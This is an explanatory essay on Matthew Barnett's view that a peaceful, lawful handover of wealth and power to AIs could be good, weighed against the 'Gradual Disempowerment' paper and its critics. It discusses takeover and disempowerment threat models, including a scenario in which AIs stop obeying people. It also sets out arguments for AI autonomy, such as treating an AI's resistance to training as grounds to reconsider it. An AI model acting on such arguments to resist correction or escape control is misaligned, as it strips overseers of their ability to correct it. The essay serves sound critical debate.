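# Matthew Barnett's case that a gradual, lawful transfer of power to AIs need not be a catastrophe

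## The warning about gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AIs replace people in them, without a sudden seizure of power. The researchers who introduced the term argue that even a peaceful loss of influence could end in catastrophe. Matthew Barnett also expects AIs to end up with most of the world's wealth and influence, but he argues that the outcome could be good, or at least not bad, if it comes about through law, trade and property rights rather than force.

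Barnett is a former researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, and a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup whose stated aim is to "enable the full automation of the economy". Dyos's *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025) reports that he had already left Epoch when Mechanize launched in April 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize* quotes the launch announcement, which lists Barnett with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, two Epoch colleagues. Barnett therefore works to bring about the future he defends. He makes his case mostly in posts and comments on X and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two discussion sites that host much of the argument about AI risk.

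### Why institutions have served people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published the warning in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper contrasts a gradual loss of human power with the more familiar scenario in which AIs suddenly become far more capable, or coordinate a betrayal, and overpower their makers. A version appeared in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

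Their argument depends on an unusual use of the word "alignment". Most researchers apply it to individual AIs, calling an AI aligned if it pursues the goals its designers intend and unaligned if it has goals of its own that people do not share. Kulveit and colleagues use the word for institutions. They consider an economy or government aligned to the extent that it rewards and produces outcomes that satisfy human preferences. They think present institutions are "fairly aligned", but that nothing guarantees they will stay that way.

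People keep institutions aligned deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also just by being indispensable, since no economy, army or ministry has ever run without human labour and thought. A government that lets its workers starve loses its revenue, and a general can't fight if his soldiers desert. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues suspect that most of us underrate this implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. History holds plenty of seized property, revoked rights and genocide, but the regimes responsible still depended on people, and those that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

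That dependence would end if AI could do nearly every job better or more cheaply than people. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees do. The argument does not depend on any AI seeking power or disobeying an order.

### The economy, the state and culture

In the economy, wages connect production to what people want. In one of the paper's examples, coffee reaches a café because people with incomes will pay for it, and everyone along the supply chain earns something by helping to deliver it. As AIs take over the work, less of the world's spending comes from people with wages and more from firms and AIs buying what the machine economy needs. Competition drives this change, because a company that keeps its human staff out of principle has higher costs than a rival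 that doesn't, and it shrinks or closes. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In a relative loss, people live well while their share of economic power dwindles. In an absolute loss, they can no longer get the resources they need.

Governments have depended on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states to show what happens when that dependence weakens. These states live on income from resources such as oil rather than taxes on their citizens' work. Rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes have less reason to give them a say, and a government that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in much the same position. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the comparison to living standards, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries where most citizens live in "abject poverty". That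 is a fair worry about Venezuela but plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money supports a comfortable life for most citizens, though they have little power over their rulers. Rentier states are better evidence that people lose their political voice than that they lose their livelihood, and this difference matters a good deal in a dispute with someone like Barnett.

Duvenaud described a more active version of the mechanism to Wiblin. In his account, liberal democracy spread because countries that educated and enfranchised their people built stronger economies and armies. Once machines do the producing and the fighting, that advantage disappears, and citizens who live on state payments can improve their lot only by agitating for larger ones. Governments can tolerate protest while most people have jobs to go to, but Duvenaud thinks that if 30% or 40% of the population were free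 to block roads all day, a state would have to restrict protest or collapse, whichever party held office. This is speculation about future societies, though it has some support from historical work. According to the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, has studied with Allan Dafoe how competition between states can lead them to treat their citizens worse.

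Culture has depended on people even more completely, because only human minds could carry it. An idea that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. AIs now write, compose and keep people company. They can learn from one another's output, so ideas may spread without having to suit human minds. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Accounts of its behaviour spread online, and later models learned from them.

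*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with a chatbot for exchanges that could lead users to distorted beliefs, or to judgements and actions that are not really their own. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had this potential, the highest share of any topic. The figure measures potential harm to individuals, not harm done, and it does not show that a whole culture is drifting away from human interests.

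### How one loss leads to another

If people lost influence only in the economy, they could use the state to win it back, by taxing AI firms or reserving jobs for humans. Kulveit and colleagues expect that remedy to weaken just when people need it. The firms that profit from replacing workers will spend part of the profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and friendlier rules and attitudes will then let them replace more workers and earn more. Governments will also gain new ways to influence what citizens read and believe, which will make it harder for citizens to organise against the government or the firms.

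The authors do not say that the process must start in any particular place. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it starts in culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. A distorted culture therefore leads to bad politics, then bad economic regulation, then faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. In support, the paper claims that social media algorithms have already shifted election outcomes, but it cites only a work from 2014 for this. The loop is coherent, but that evidence is too weak to establish its first step.

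This is also why Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual AIs is not enough. Even if every AI does exactly what its operator asks, and each instruction serves the person who gives it, the combined result may be one that nobody would have chosen. A company's AI might help the company cut its payroll and lobby for lighter rules. A minister's AI might draft better policy than the minister's staff, until the minister mostly passes its advice along, which Duvenaud expects voters to welcome at first. *Who's in Charge?* describes an earlier stage, before AIs act alone, in which teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working without AI. If the teams' output departs from what the people would have valued on their own, important work drifts away from human values while humans are still nominally doing it.

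### From lost influence to extinction

People could lose their influence and still live comfortably, so the claim that gradual disempowerment might kill everyone needs a further argument. Kulveit and colleagues argue briefly that the loss would be global and permanent, and that human flourishing requires substantial resources. No unaffected society would remain to help or to copy, and later generations could not correct the mistake. People need farmland, energy and a liveable climate, so keeping them alive always means forgoing other uses of those things. If people had no way to press their claim to these resources, they would survive only as long as others let them.

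In his interview, Duvenaud says life would probably improve at first, as goods and services become cheap and people live in something like luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes when that economy has doubled enough times for land or power to run short. He imagines perhaps ten or a hundred people living on an acre whose sunlight and energy could instead run millions of virtual beings, in a wider society that has come to see the arrangement as decadent. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not go on collecting some small rent forever. He concludes that they would be "in a very vulnerable position", which is a weaker claim than that they would die.

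*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment from extinction. In its analysis, people might remain numerous and prosperous but still be permanently disempowered if they had lost meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Kulveit and colleagues would count that as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because they use the term to include an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. Their case therefore has a weaker form, in which people lose control for good, and a stronger form, in which they die out. The weaker form needs far fewer assumptions, but it leaves open how bad the loss would be.

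### How much the argument establishes

The paper argues from history and incentives, with no experiment and no estimate of how likely the outcome is. Its best-supported claim is that institutions have treated people well partly because they relied on them. The rest is conjecture: that AIs will outcompete people in almost every role, that votes and laws will fail once people are no longer needed, and that nobody will be able to reverse the loss. The authors say only that extinction "could plausibly" result. No one has seen a society without human labour, which explains why people might overlook the danger but also means that no past case can confirm it. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in the relevant social sciences and has invited historians and economists to do better.

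A later paper, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines the gradual disempowerment scenario alongside a similar one by Kasirzadeh and objects that both take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. The objection has limited force, because the scenario requires only that AI become good and cheap enough to replace people in most of the roles that give them influence.

"Gradual Disempowerment" concedes that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. It proposes tracking how much of the economy and of public decision-making has passed to AIs, and limiting the shift through measures such as required human oversight of important decisions and taxes on AI revenue. It also proposes strengthening people's influence through better democratic processes and AI delegates that represent their interests faithfully, and calls for research into how whole societies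 of people and AIs behave, as distinct from single systems. Most of these measures depend on governments that still answer to their citizens, so by the paper's own reasoning they have to come early. The 2026 paper on token taxes, which would tax the units of text that AI models process, urges legislators to act before governments lose the incentive to do so.

Since then, researchers have mainly worked on making the claims testable. Four of the authors organised a workshop on the long-run outcomes of advanced AI on 14 July 2025, described in Schaeffer's *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (2025). The organisers announced a third for May 2026, with sessions on political economy and on AIs as independent economic actors. Turan, who heads the forecasting platform Metaculus, has been working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud and the AI researcher Alec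 Radford are building language models trained only on text from before a date such as 1930. They want to check whether a method for predicting later headlines works on the past before anyone applies it to the future. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends that more people work on the problem but notes disagreement over how serious it is.

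Part of that disagreement is about values rather than forecasts. Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By doom he means the destruction of almost everything he values, whether through a sudden takeover or a gradual one. Wiblin asked him what the figure would be if he considered it good for the future to be dynamic and full of intelligent beings doing things he does not now find beautiful, and Duvenaud said 5% or 10%. Barnett, in a comment on the EA Forum, put the chance that intelligent life goes extinct this century at around 1%. The two men are estimating different things, since a world containing only thinking machines would count as survival in Barnett's figure and most likely as doom in Duvenaud's.

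Barnett had raised this question on the day the paper came out, 30 January 2025. Less than five hours after Kulveit posted it to the EA Forum, Barnett commented to ask what its authors thought of his argument that a gradual and peaceful disempowerment of humanity "could be a good thing from an impartial ethical perspective".

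## Barnett's claim and the moral argument for it

Barnett had set out the argument three weeks earlier, in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025). He thinks biological humans are very unlikely to remain dominant by any measure, even under strict rules meant to keep AI under control. He expects them to become economically obsolete, though people who enhance their own minds may share in the AIs' wealth and influence. He also expects the legal system to change fundamentally to accommodate AIs. In the scenario he finds most likely, ordinary people have time to prepare, and they either retire in comfort or join the AIs by uploading (copying their minds onto computers).

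### What counts as peaceful

Barnett defines peaceful disempowerment as a decline in humanity's dominance without major violence or catastrophe. People lose most of their relative share of wealth, prestige and decision-making authority, but they continue to live alongside AIs and cooperate with them. He explicitly excludes transitions in which AIs later try to wipe people out, or subvert law and politics so completely that people lose all their rights. He also excludes those in which AIs heat the atmosphere until humans can't survive, or steal humanity's wealth and leave people dramatically poorer.

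That wording leaves out cases where AIs ruin people without stealing anything, but Barnett does not defend mass destitution even when every step towards it is legal. In the LessWrong thread *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a commenter asked him about AIs that lawfully buy up farmland for other uses until large numbers of people can no longer provide for themselves. Barnett answered that it would be bad if a large fraction of humanity became destitute and died, whoever caused it. He thought this unlikely because automation would create enough wealth to provide for everyone easily.

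### The aristocracy comparison

Barnett takes his main historical comparison from Beren, an AI researcher and blogger, who used it to make a different point. Beren was answering people who expect humans to keep control of an automated economy because they will own its capital. Humans would then be an aristocracy, living off what they own while AIs do the work. Landowning aristocrats were in the same position when the Industrial Revolution began. They owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed enormous investment. Within one or two centuries, the aristocrats were minor players at best.

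Beren gives several reasons. Capital shifted from farmland to factories and railways, which earned much higher returns. Most of the growth came from new firms, which often started with a small loan and then financed themselves. Landowners couldn't tell how much a site was worth to a factory owner, so they couldn't set rents high enough to capture the whole gain. Whatever they failed to capture became someone else's capital and compounded. Suppose the original owners capture 99% of the value in each round of growth and newcomers get the rest. After n rounds the original owners hold 0.99^n of the total, which is about 37% after a hundred rounds. Beren thinks the real rate is probably below half, and at one half their share drops under 1% in seven rounds. Faster growth shortens each round, so their share falls sooner.

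Barnett accepts that ownership won't preserve human dominance, but he argues that many aristocrats did very well as individuals by investing in industry, even as their class declined. Others didn't invest and still kept or improved their standard of living, because most of the new wealth came from growth and not at their expense. Everyone else gained too, which is why few people now regret the aristocracy's decline. Beren also thinks people might live in great abundance while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero, but wants to prevent self-supporting populations of AIs from emerging at all, while Barnett would give them legal rights.

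The comparison with aristocrats has two weaknesses. First, Barnett grants that violence "occasionally erupted" against them, but this understates a record that includes the French and Russian revolutions. The Bolsheviks took the Russian nobility's land without compensation, while British landowners mostly lost their dominance without being ruined. A class can therefore lose its dominance and keep its comforts, but we can't conclude from these examples that it usually does. Second, aristocrats had much in common with the people who displaced them. Industrialists needed the same food and air, and they married into the old families. AIs need neither, and nobody yet knows how humans could join them by uploading their minds.

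Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on AI risk, commented on Barnett's post that other people had gained on the aristocracy by earning wages, and he doubted that AIs could do the same. He argued that because anyone can copy an AI, and some AIs would surely work for no more than the cost of running them, competition would drive wages down to that level. He also thought most customers would prefer AIs that do as they are told. Barnett replied that freed slaves mostly started with nothing and still gained some autonomy through paid work. He thought early AIs could earn more than subsistence because labour today is scarce relative to capital, and he imagined GPT-4o, then a current chatbot model, owning itself and selling its services for $20 a month. He also expected some AIs to become independent through errors in training or by outliving the person they served. Others would be independent because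 people will want to create independent minds, much as they want children.

If Finnveden is right, people might keep their wealth longer than Barnett expects. But the future Barnett describes would also be less attractive, since the AIs who are supposed to benefit from it would mostly earn just enough to keep running. Barnett sees nothing inherently wrong with that.

### Substrate, children and servants

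Barnett uses the aristocracy comparison to show that people need not suffer. He thinks the transition could also be positively good, because AIs may matter morally too. He argues that we should not discriminate against cognitively sophisticated beings because of their substrate, the material their minds run on. We let children grow up, take on an adult's freedoms and use them to become powerful. If an AI has the mental capacities that we think entitle a person to freedom, Barnett sees no justification for refusing it the same freedom.

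Barnett also imagines a proposal to "align" genetically engineered children with their parents, so that each child existed entirely to serve them. The children would be protected from abuse but have no independent rights. If one of them came to want something else, even something as harmless as collecting paperclips, the owners could replace the child or rewrite its preferences. Most people would find this horrifying, and Barnett thinks the usual plan for AIs differs mainly in substrate. The philosopher Adam Bales supports part of this argument in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), where he argues that if AIs have moral status, designing them as willing servants would violate their autonomy.

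Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the more it satisfies the preferences of all beings that have them. On this view, it is wrong to thwart the child in his example who wants to collect paperclips, but a child engineered to want only to serve gets everything it wants. Objecting to the creation of that second child requires something like Bales's appeal to autonomy. This matters because developers largely shape what their AIs want. One commenter on Barnett's post remarked that if Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of the time, had legal rights, it would sign them all back to its developer, Anthropic, when asked nicely.

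Another commenter asked how AI rights could be compatible with training, since rewriting a person's brain in the same way would be a crime. Barnett compared fine-tuning, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour, to raising a child. In his view, an AI's interests matter more as it becomes a coherent individual with long-term goals, though he had no firm rule for when that happens. He suggested that if an AI unexpectedly resisted training in a sophisticated way, that would be a strong reason to reconsider.

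Many people reject the comparison with children because children tend to grow up wanting worthwhile things, whereas AIs might spend the future making paperclips or calculating digits of pi. Barnett sees little reason to expect such dull goals and thinks advanced AIs will develop psychologies as rich and varied as ours. This is a guess, and even if he is right, an AI could have intricate goals that include nothing a person would recognise as love or beauty. A preference utilitarian could still call the satisfaction of those goals good, but Duvenaud counts a future without the things he values as doom.

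Kulveit objects that most people want their own children to inherit the future, and that nobody alive has the right to decide otherwise for every later generation. He makes this argument in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on the view that AIs should replace humanity. Barnett has said he feels much more loyalty to the people who exist now than to the human species and its possible descendants, so in his view a future that treats living people well and then passes to AIs doesn't betray anyone.

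Consciousness is harder to deal with. Barnett argues that it seems widespread among animals, so it probably does something useful and might arise in AIs that behave similarly. He also thinks the perception and long-term planning an agent needs are probably enough for many morally relevant forms of consciousness. Guillaume Corlouer, another commenter, replied that sophisticated thinking might occur without any experience, and that nobody can tell without a working theory of consciousness. If AIs do think without experience, handing them the future could mean handing it to beings for whom nothing is good or bad. Animals are weak evidence about AIs, since every conscious animal we know of has an evolved nervous system. Preference utilitarianism allows Barnett to say that preferences count even without feelings, but as Corlouer noted, the idea that unfelt preferences matter in themselves is much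 less intuitive.

Barnett concedes that people have long experience of how children turn out and almost none of how AIs will, and that this justifies extending freedoms to AIs step by step and restricting those that prove dangerous. He thinks the law should aim at whatever mix of freedoms and limits best serves humans and AIs together. But he rejects the idea that an AI's failure to share human preferences is reason enough to delete or replace it. One reply to him, in the discussion of *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, is that shifting attention from AI welfare to economic rights favours the most powerful AIs over the most vulnerable ones.

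### Handing over only to wiser AIs

Some people who welcome a transfer of power to AIs would still reject the one Barnett describes. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be wiser, faster and more virtuous than people. The author, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The essay suggests economic and political rights for digital minds as one promising route, which is close to Barnett's proposal. But it requires AIs to be demonstrably aligned, good at moral philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in what they want and highly intelligent before they get control. They should also have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company.

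Bentham's Bulldog compares a world optimised for the correct moral values, one that follows a compromise among reasonable moral theories, and one that nobody steers towards any particular values. The author guesses that the compromise has less than 10% of the value of the best world, and the unguided world less than 10% of the value of the compromise. If so, an unguided future loses more than 99% of the best world's value. A transfer driven by markets and property rights, with AIs pursuing whatever goals they have, looks a lot like the unguided case.

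These percentages are guesses, and Barnett's view of morality gives him a reason not to accept them. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it matters enormously which AIs take over, because there may be moral truths that wise AIs could discover. Barnett regards morality mostly as an expression of his own preferences about the world, and he does not require AIs to discover the right values before they may pursue their own.

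### Did Barnett change his mind?

On 6 October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, published *The future of AI is already written*, a manifesto in which they argue that societies develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They cite near-simultaneous inventions such as the telephone and the jet engine. They conclude that full automation will come anyway and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. They also call it desirable, chiefly for the medical cures and abundance it would bring. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the startup Workshop Labs, replied in *Technocalvinism* that people can still influence which technologies arrive first.

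Kulveit was harsher, calling the post an example of what happens when "smart people do evil things" and their minds supply the justification. Another commenter objected that the authors seemed to have held similar views well before they started Mechanize. Kulveit replied by citing a comment Barnett had written about two years earlier. It described a scenario in which AI and robots go from producing 10% of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. Humans retire and hand over real power while keeping their titles. The AIs are content to work for people at first, but their values drift, and eventually they decide to stop listening. The result is human disempowerment or extinction. Barnett had called this "somewhat likely" and "very bad", but added that AI might help people foresee the outcome and avoid it. Kulveit thought the 2025 post conveniently left out that last point.

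Barnett replied that his views had changed on some questions, but less than Kulveit inferred. He said he had chosen his words poorly and failed to distinguish violent disempowerment, which he considers morally bad, from a peaceful and voluntary transfer. He quoted another of his 2023 comments: "A peaceful AI takeover would be good, IMO." In April 2024, a year before Mechanize launched, he had listed in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* the ideas that made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less inclined to support heavy regulation.

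Barnett acknowledges that he stands to profit from faster AI, but the record shows that he held the central moral view before he had a company to defend. Even if Kulveit were right about the motive, that would not show that the argument is wrong. Barnett's explanation of the old comment is less convincing. The scenario involves no sudden seizure of power, and humans give up control willingly until the AIs stop obeying. Barnett says it is still his best guess for how things could go wrong with AI, so he accepts that a transfer can begin gradually and voluntarily and still end badly.

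### The case for speed

Barnett also told Kulveit that he wants AI to come sooner because it will bring medical breakthroughs that could save billions of lives. He makes this argument most fully in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He would accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by only one point, because faster medical progress might save nearly a billion people who would otherwise die in that decade.

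With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so his refusal follows from his figures. But those figures are optimistic, because they require AI to prevent most deaths almost as soon as it arrives. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 600 million in a decade. If AI prevented only a tenth of those deaths, the ten-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused. Barnett also refuses because he doesn't think a delay would do much for safety. He argues that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use, and he expects the same of AI.

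This sum leaves out everyone not yet born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in an earlier essay, "Astronomical Waste", that extinction would prevent more than 10^23 future lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs any benefit from faster progress. Barnett replies that this argument holds for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind, but not for AIs, which would build a civilisation of their own. He calls the second case a catastrophe of replacement, a disaster for the people alive today that would not end the long-term future. He had made the same contrast in *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*.

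One critic pointed out that the long-term future can be left out of the calculation only if a civilisation of AIs would be worth almost exactly as much as a human one. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now would probably just postpone the end of human control, and that the extra time would be very short by astronomical standards. But a delay might also change which AIs take over, and this is the main reason to want a delay for anyone who shares Bentham's Bulldog's worries. Barnett responds that advocates of delay have to show that it would have a lasting and predictable effect on the far future, which he considers an extraordinarily strong claim.

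Bostrom has since examined the question from the standpoint of people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing AI far more capable than people to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best course is to move fast and then pause briefly. This gives Barnett only limited support, because Bostrom said in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that he was isolating one moral consideration and would not endorse that standpoint all things considered.

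### The moral claim and the prediction

Barnett makes a moral claim, that peaceful disempowerment would be acceptable or even good, and a prediction, that a gradual and lawful transfer of power would stay peaceful. His definition of peaceful disempowerment makes the moral claim much easier to defend, because it rules out AIs killing people, robbing them or stripping them of their rights, which is most of what his critics fear. The remaining objection is to the loss of collective control itself. Kulveit and his co-authors would call that loss an existential catastrophe if it were irreversible. They and Barnett differ here over values, so evidence about AI won't settle the disagreement.

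The prediction is about what AIs will do over a very long time, and the definition doesn't show whether it is true. Because Barnett excludes any transition in which AIs later turn hostile, nobody could be sure that a transition was peaceful while it was under way. By the time people found out that it wasn't, they might have no power to reverse it.

In *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* (2026), Barnett compares humanity to a hunter-gatherer tribe facing the spread of agriculture. The tribe might have seen farming as the end of the world, yet the world turned out to be much larger than the tribe. Barnett acknowledges that war, slavery and population replacement wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures. He predicts that people and AIs will coexist peacefully, and says it would be "a terrible tragedy" if AIs turned violent. The comparison may persuade someone to care about the newcomers,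 but it is a poor precedent for a peaceful transition.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit warns against sliding from the claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable to the much stronger claim that the forms likely to happen by default are good. Barnett openly defends both claims, but his arguments about children and substrate support only the weaker one. For the stronger one he relies on property, trade and law, and on the idea that AIs with legal rights would have less reason to fight. Ian Turner questioned this reasoning in January 2025, in the comments under the post by Kulveit and colleagues. He asked what people would have left to trade once machines did almost everything better, and what "peacefully and lawfully" could mean if people had also lost their influence over the law and the use of force.

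## Whether people would keep enough to live well

Barnett replied to Turner that people would trade what they own. In a working legal system, they could hold land, businesses and investments and exchange them for whatever AIs make, much as retirees now live on savings and pensions without selling their labour. Even if every AI obeys the law, this works only if people own enough to begin with and can still afford what they need.

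### Why wages would collapse

Barnett doesn't expect people to live on wages for long. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), which he wrote while at Epoch, starts from a standard economic model, Y = A·L^a·K^b, in which output (Y) depends on technology (A), labour (L) and physical capital such as factories and roads (K). In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, here a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. Because a is less than 1, more labour lowers wages unless capital and technology grow fast enough to offset this. An AI that can do any human job counts as labour, so building AIs in huge numbers has the same effect as adding billions of workers.

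Advances in technology may offset the downward pressure on wages for years, and Barnett thinks wages might even rise at first. But technology has physical limits, and investment can't add to the supply of land. When more labour and capital use the same land, each extra worker adds less, as happened in farming societies before the Industrial Revolution. Wages in those societies stopped falling at subsistence level, because below it workers starved and labour became scarce. Wages could fall below that level if AIs could do the same work on less energy than a human body needs. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below human subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

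A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, because AIs will gain by leaving some tasks to people and concentrating on others. Barnett accepts that this could give people work, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that their pay would buy enough food.

### Living on assets and transfers

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect dividends, rents, pensions and welfare payments to more than replace wages. They compare the future of adults with the decline of child labour. Farming families once put children to work from about the age of five because they couldn't afford not to, and stopped when machines had made them richer. Over the last hundred years, developed countries have raised public social spending, which includes pensions, healthcare and unemployment benefits, from single-digit percentages of GDP to between 15%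 and 35%. Barnett and his coauthors expect automation to push it higher.

Their model for such a society is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and only citizens qualify for most welfare benefits. Citizens can retire at 50, and the minimum pension is over $5,700 a month. Much of this wealth comes from natural gas rather than the migrants' work, so Qatar is weak evidence about how much a large workforce can earn for a small elite. It does show that a minority can live very comfortably on income it doesn't work for, if it controls who gets a share.

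In the essay, Barnett and his co-founders call a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate of what full automation would bring. If US tax revenue rose in proportion, they write, the government could fix the shortfall in Social Security, lower the retirement age to 18 and pay the average adult over $150,000 a year.

The payments would be roughly affordable if the economy grew tenfold. The US has about 270 million adults, so the payments would cost about $40 trillion a year, or about 13% of a GDP ten times today's roughly $30 trillion. If federal revenue also grew tenfold, from about $5 trillion, the payments would take more than three-quarters of it, but the remainder would exceed today's entire federal budget.

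The assumption that revenue would keep pace with GDP is doubtful. Most federal revenue now comes from personal income tax and payroll taxes, which fall mainly on wages, and Barnett predicts that wages will collapse. The government would have to tax capital instead. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) why that would be hard. Investors can escape a country's taxes by putting new money elsewhere. If two countries start with equal capital earning 5% a year and one raises its tax, the other has twice as much capital after about a decade. If capital earned 100%, this would take a year at most. Land and other natural resources can't move abroad, but they earn only about 5% of world income. At that share, even a 100% tax on this income would cover less than half the cost of the payments. A country ten times richer could afford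 $150,000 per adult, but probably only if it rebuilt its tax system and other countries cooperated.

### Servants or owners

*Life after work* promises each person "an army of tireless servants", perhaps thousands of robots, whose output would go to humanity. Barnett's forum posts describe a different future. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, he calls the present legal status of AIs "functionally equivalent to slavery" and argues that capable AIs should choose their employment, earn income and own property. When *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warned of a rich but static society under a permanent ruling caste, Barnett objected that this left out the AIs, which he didn't expect to be "a vast underclass serving the whims of their human owners". Yet the Qatar comparison recommends something close to that, since Qatari citizens do so well partly because most of the workforce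 has no claim on the state. Besiroglu and Erdil co-wrote *Life after work*, so Barnett may not endorse every line of it, but he has not explained how to reconcile it with his posts.

People's income depends partly on who owns what AIs produce. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* points out that under present law AI companies own it, so the profits go to human shareholders. If AIs owned their earnings, people would keep the returns on what they already had, plus whatever they could tax or AIs chose to give them. Barnett suggests in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that aligned AIs could donate their income to the people they are aligned with, so that letting AIs own their earnings would cost people almost nothing. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that companies would have to persuade their AIs to hand over wages to cover the costs of training and running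 them, which would give the companies a stronger reason to solve alignment.

Gifts would therefore come only from the AIs that people had managed to align, and Barnett expects there to be plenty of others, which would keep their money. People could still retire comfortably if their own assets grew fast enough, but they would not have the army of servants. The $150,000 a year would depend on taxing AIs that by then had legal rights and interests of their own.

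### A larger fortune and a smaller share

People could grow far richer and still lose nearly all their share of total wealth. Suppose, as an invented example, that humans start with 100 units of capital growing at 10% a year, and AIs start with 1 unit growing at 20%. The two are equal after about 53 years. After 100 years, human wealth is about 13,800 times what it was at the start, but makes up about 1.6% of the total.

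If people want medicine, clothes or household robots, which factories can make in almost any quantity, they are very rich, and Barnett is right that their smaller share of total wealth has done them no harm. But nobody can make much more land, and AIs bid for it too. Total wealth in the example grows about 830,000-fold. If the price of land keeps pace, a fortune that could buy sixty acres at the start will buy only one after a century of growth. Fresh water and energy could become scarce in the same way once the machine economy is large enough.

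How soon this would hurt people depends on how much of the economy consists of such things. If natural resources made up 5% of all wealth, people's 1.6% share after a century would buy about a third of them, close to the proportion of the world's land that farming uses today. Twenty years later, their share would buy about 6%. Trammell and Patel think the income share of natural resources may stay low for a long time, but they expect it to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. The price of land would then rise even faster than total wealth.

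People who own land would be much safer. Their property would gain value along with the economy, and they could keep growing food on it as long as they didn't sell. But a farmer who sells to an AI at a high price leaves less farmland for everyone else, and people with no land have to pay more for food. Barnett's own article on wages describes AIs bidding up the price of land until a person can't earn enough to eat. Someone living on dividends or a fixed pension would face the same food prices.

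Barnett argues that even if AIs lawfully bought up farmland, automation would create enough wealth to feed everyone. This answer is incomplete. Greater wealth could pay for higher yields or for food from factories, both of which need less land, but it wouldn't help people outbid AIs whose wealth was growing faster. They would need a law that reserved farmland, or a tax that shared out the income from land. Barnett has opposed a near-total tax on the value of unimproved land, arguing that it would discourage the search for oil and minerals and disrupt property owners' plans. He was writing about today's economy, and his objections look weaker in one where AIs are pricing people out of food.

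The example depends on AIs' capital growing faster than people's. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives reasons to doubt that it would. He argues that people could earn the same returns by having AIs invest for them. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs did earn wages, he doubts, like Finnveden, that they would have anything left to save. Even if they did, governments could tax AI income at more than 50%. Davidson expects wealth to concentrate among a few humans, but he doesn't see why humans as a whole would lose it.

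Kulveit replied that holding a share of a fast-changing economy is harder than it sounds, citing Beren's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*. An index fund tracks today's large companies and misses the new firms that bring most of the growth, and outsiders already can't buy a share of every start-up. Davidson answered that he meant AIs would invest for people as venture capitalists do, and that only badly misaligned AIs would fail at this. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf said that most Americans and Canadians at the time had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Another commenter noted that such rules would probably keep out most AIs too, so they explain inequality among people better than they explain people losing out to AIs.

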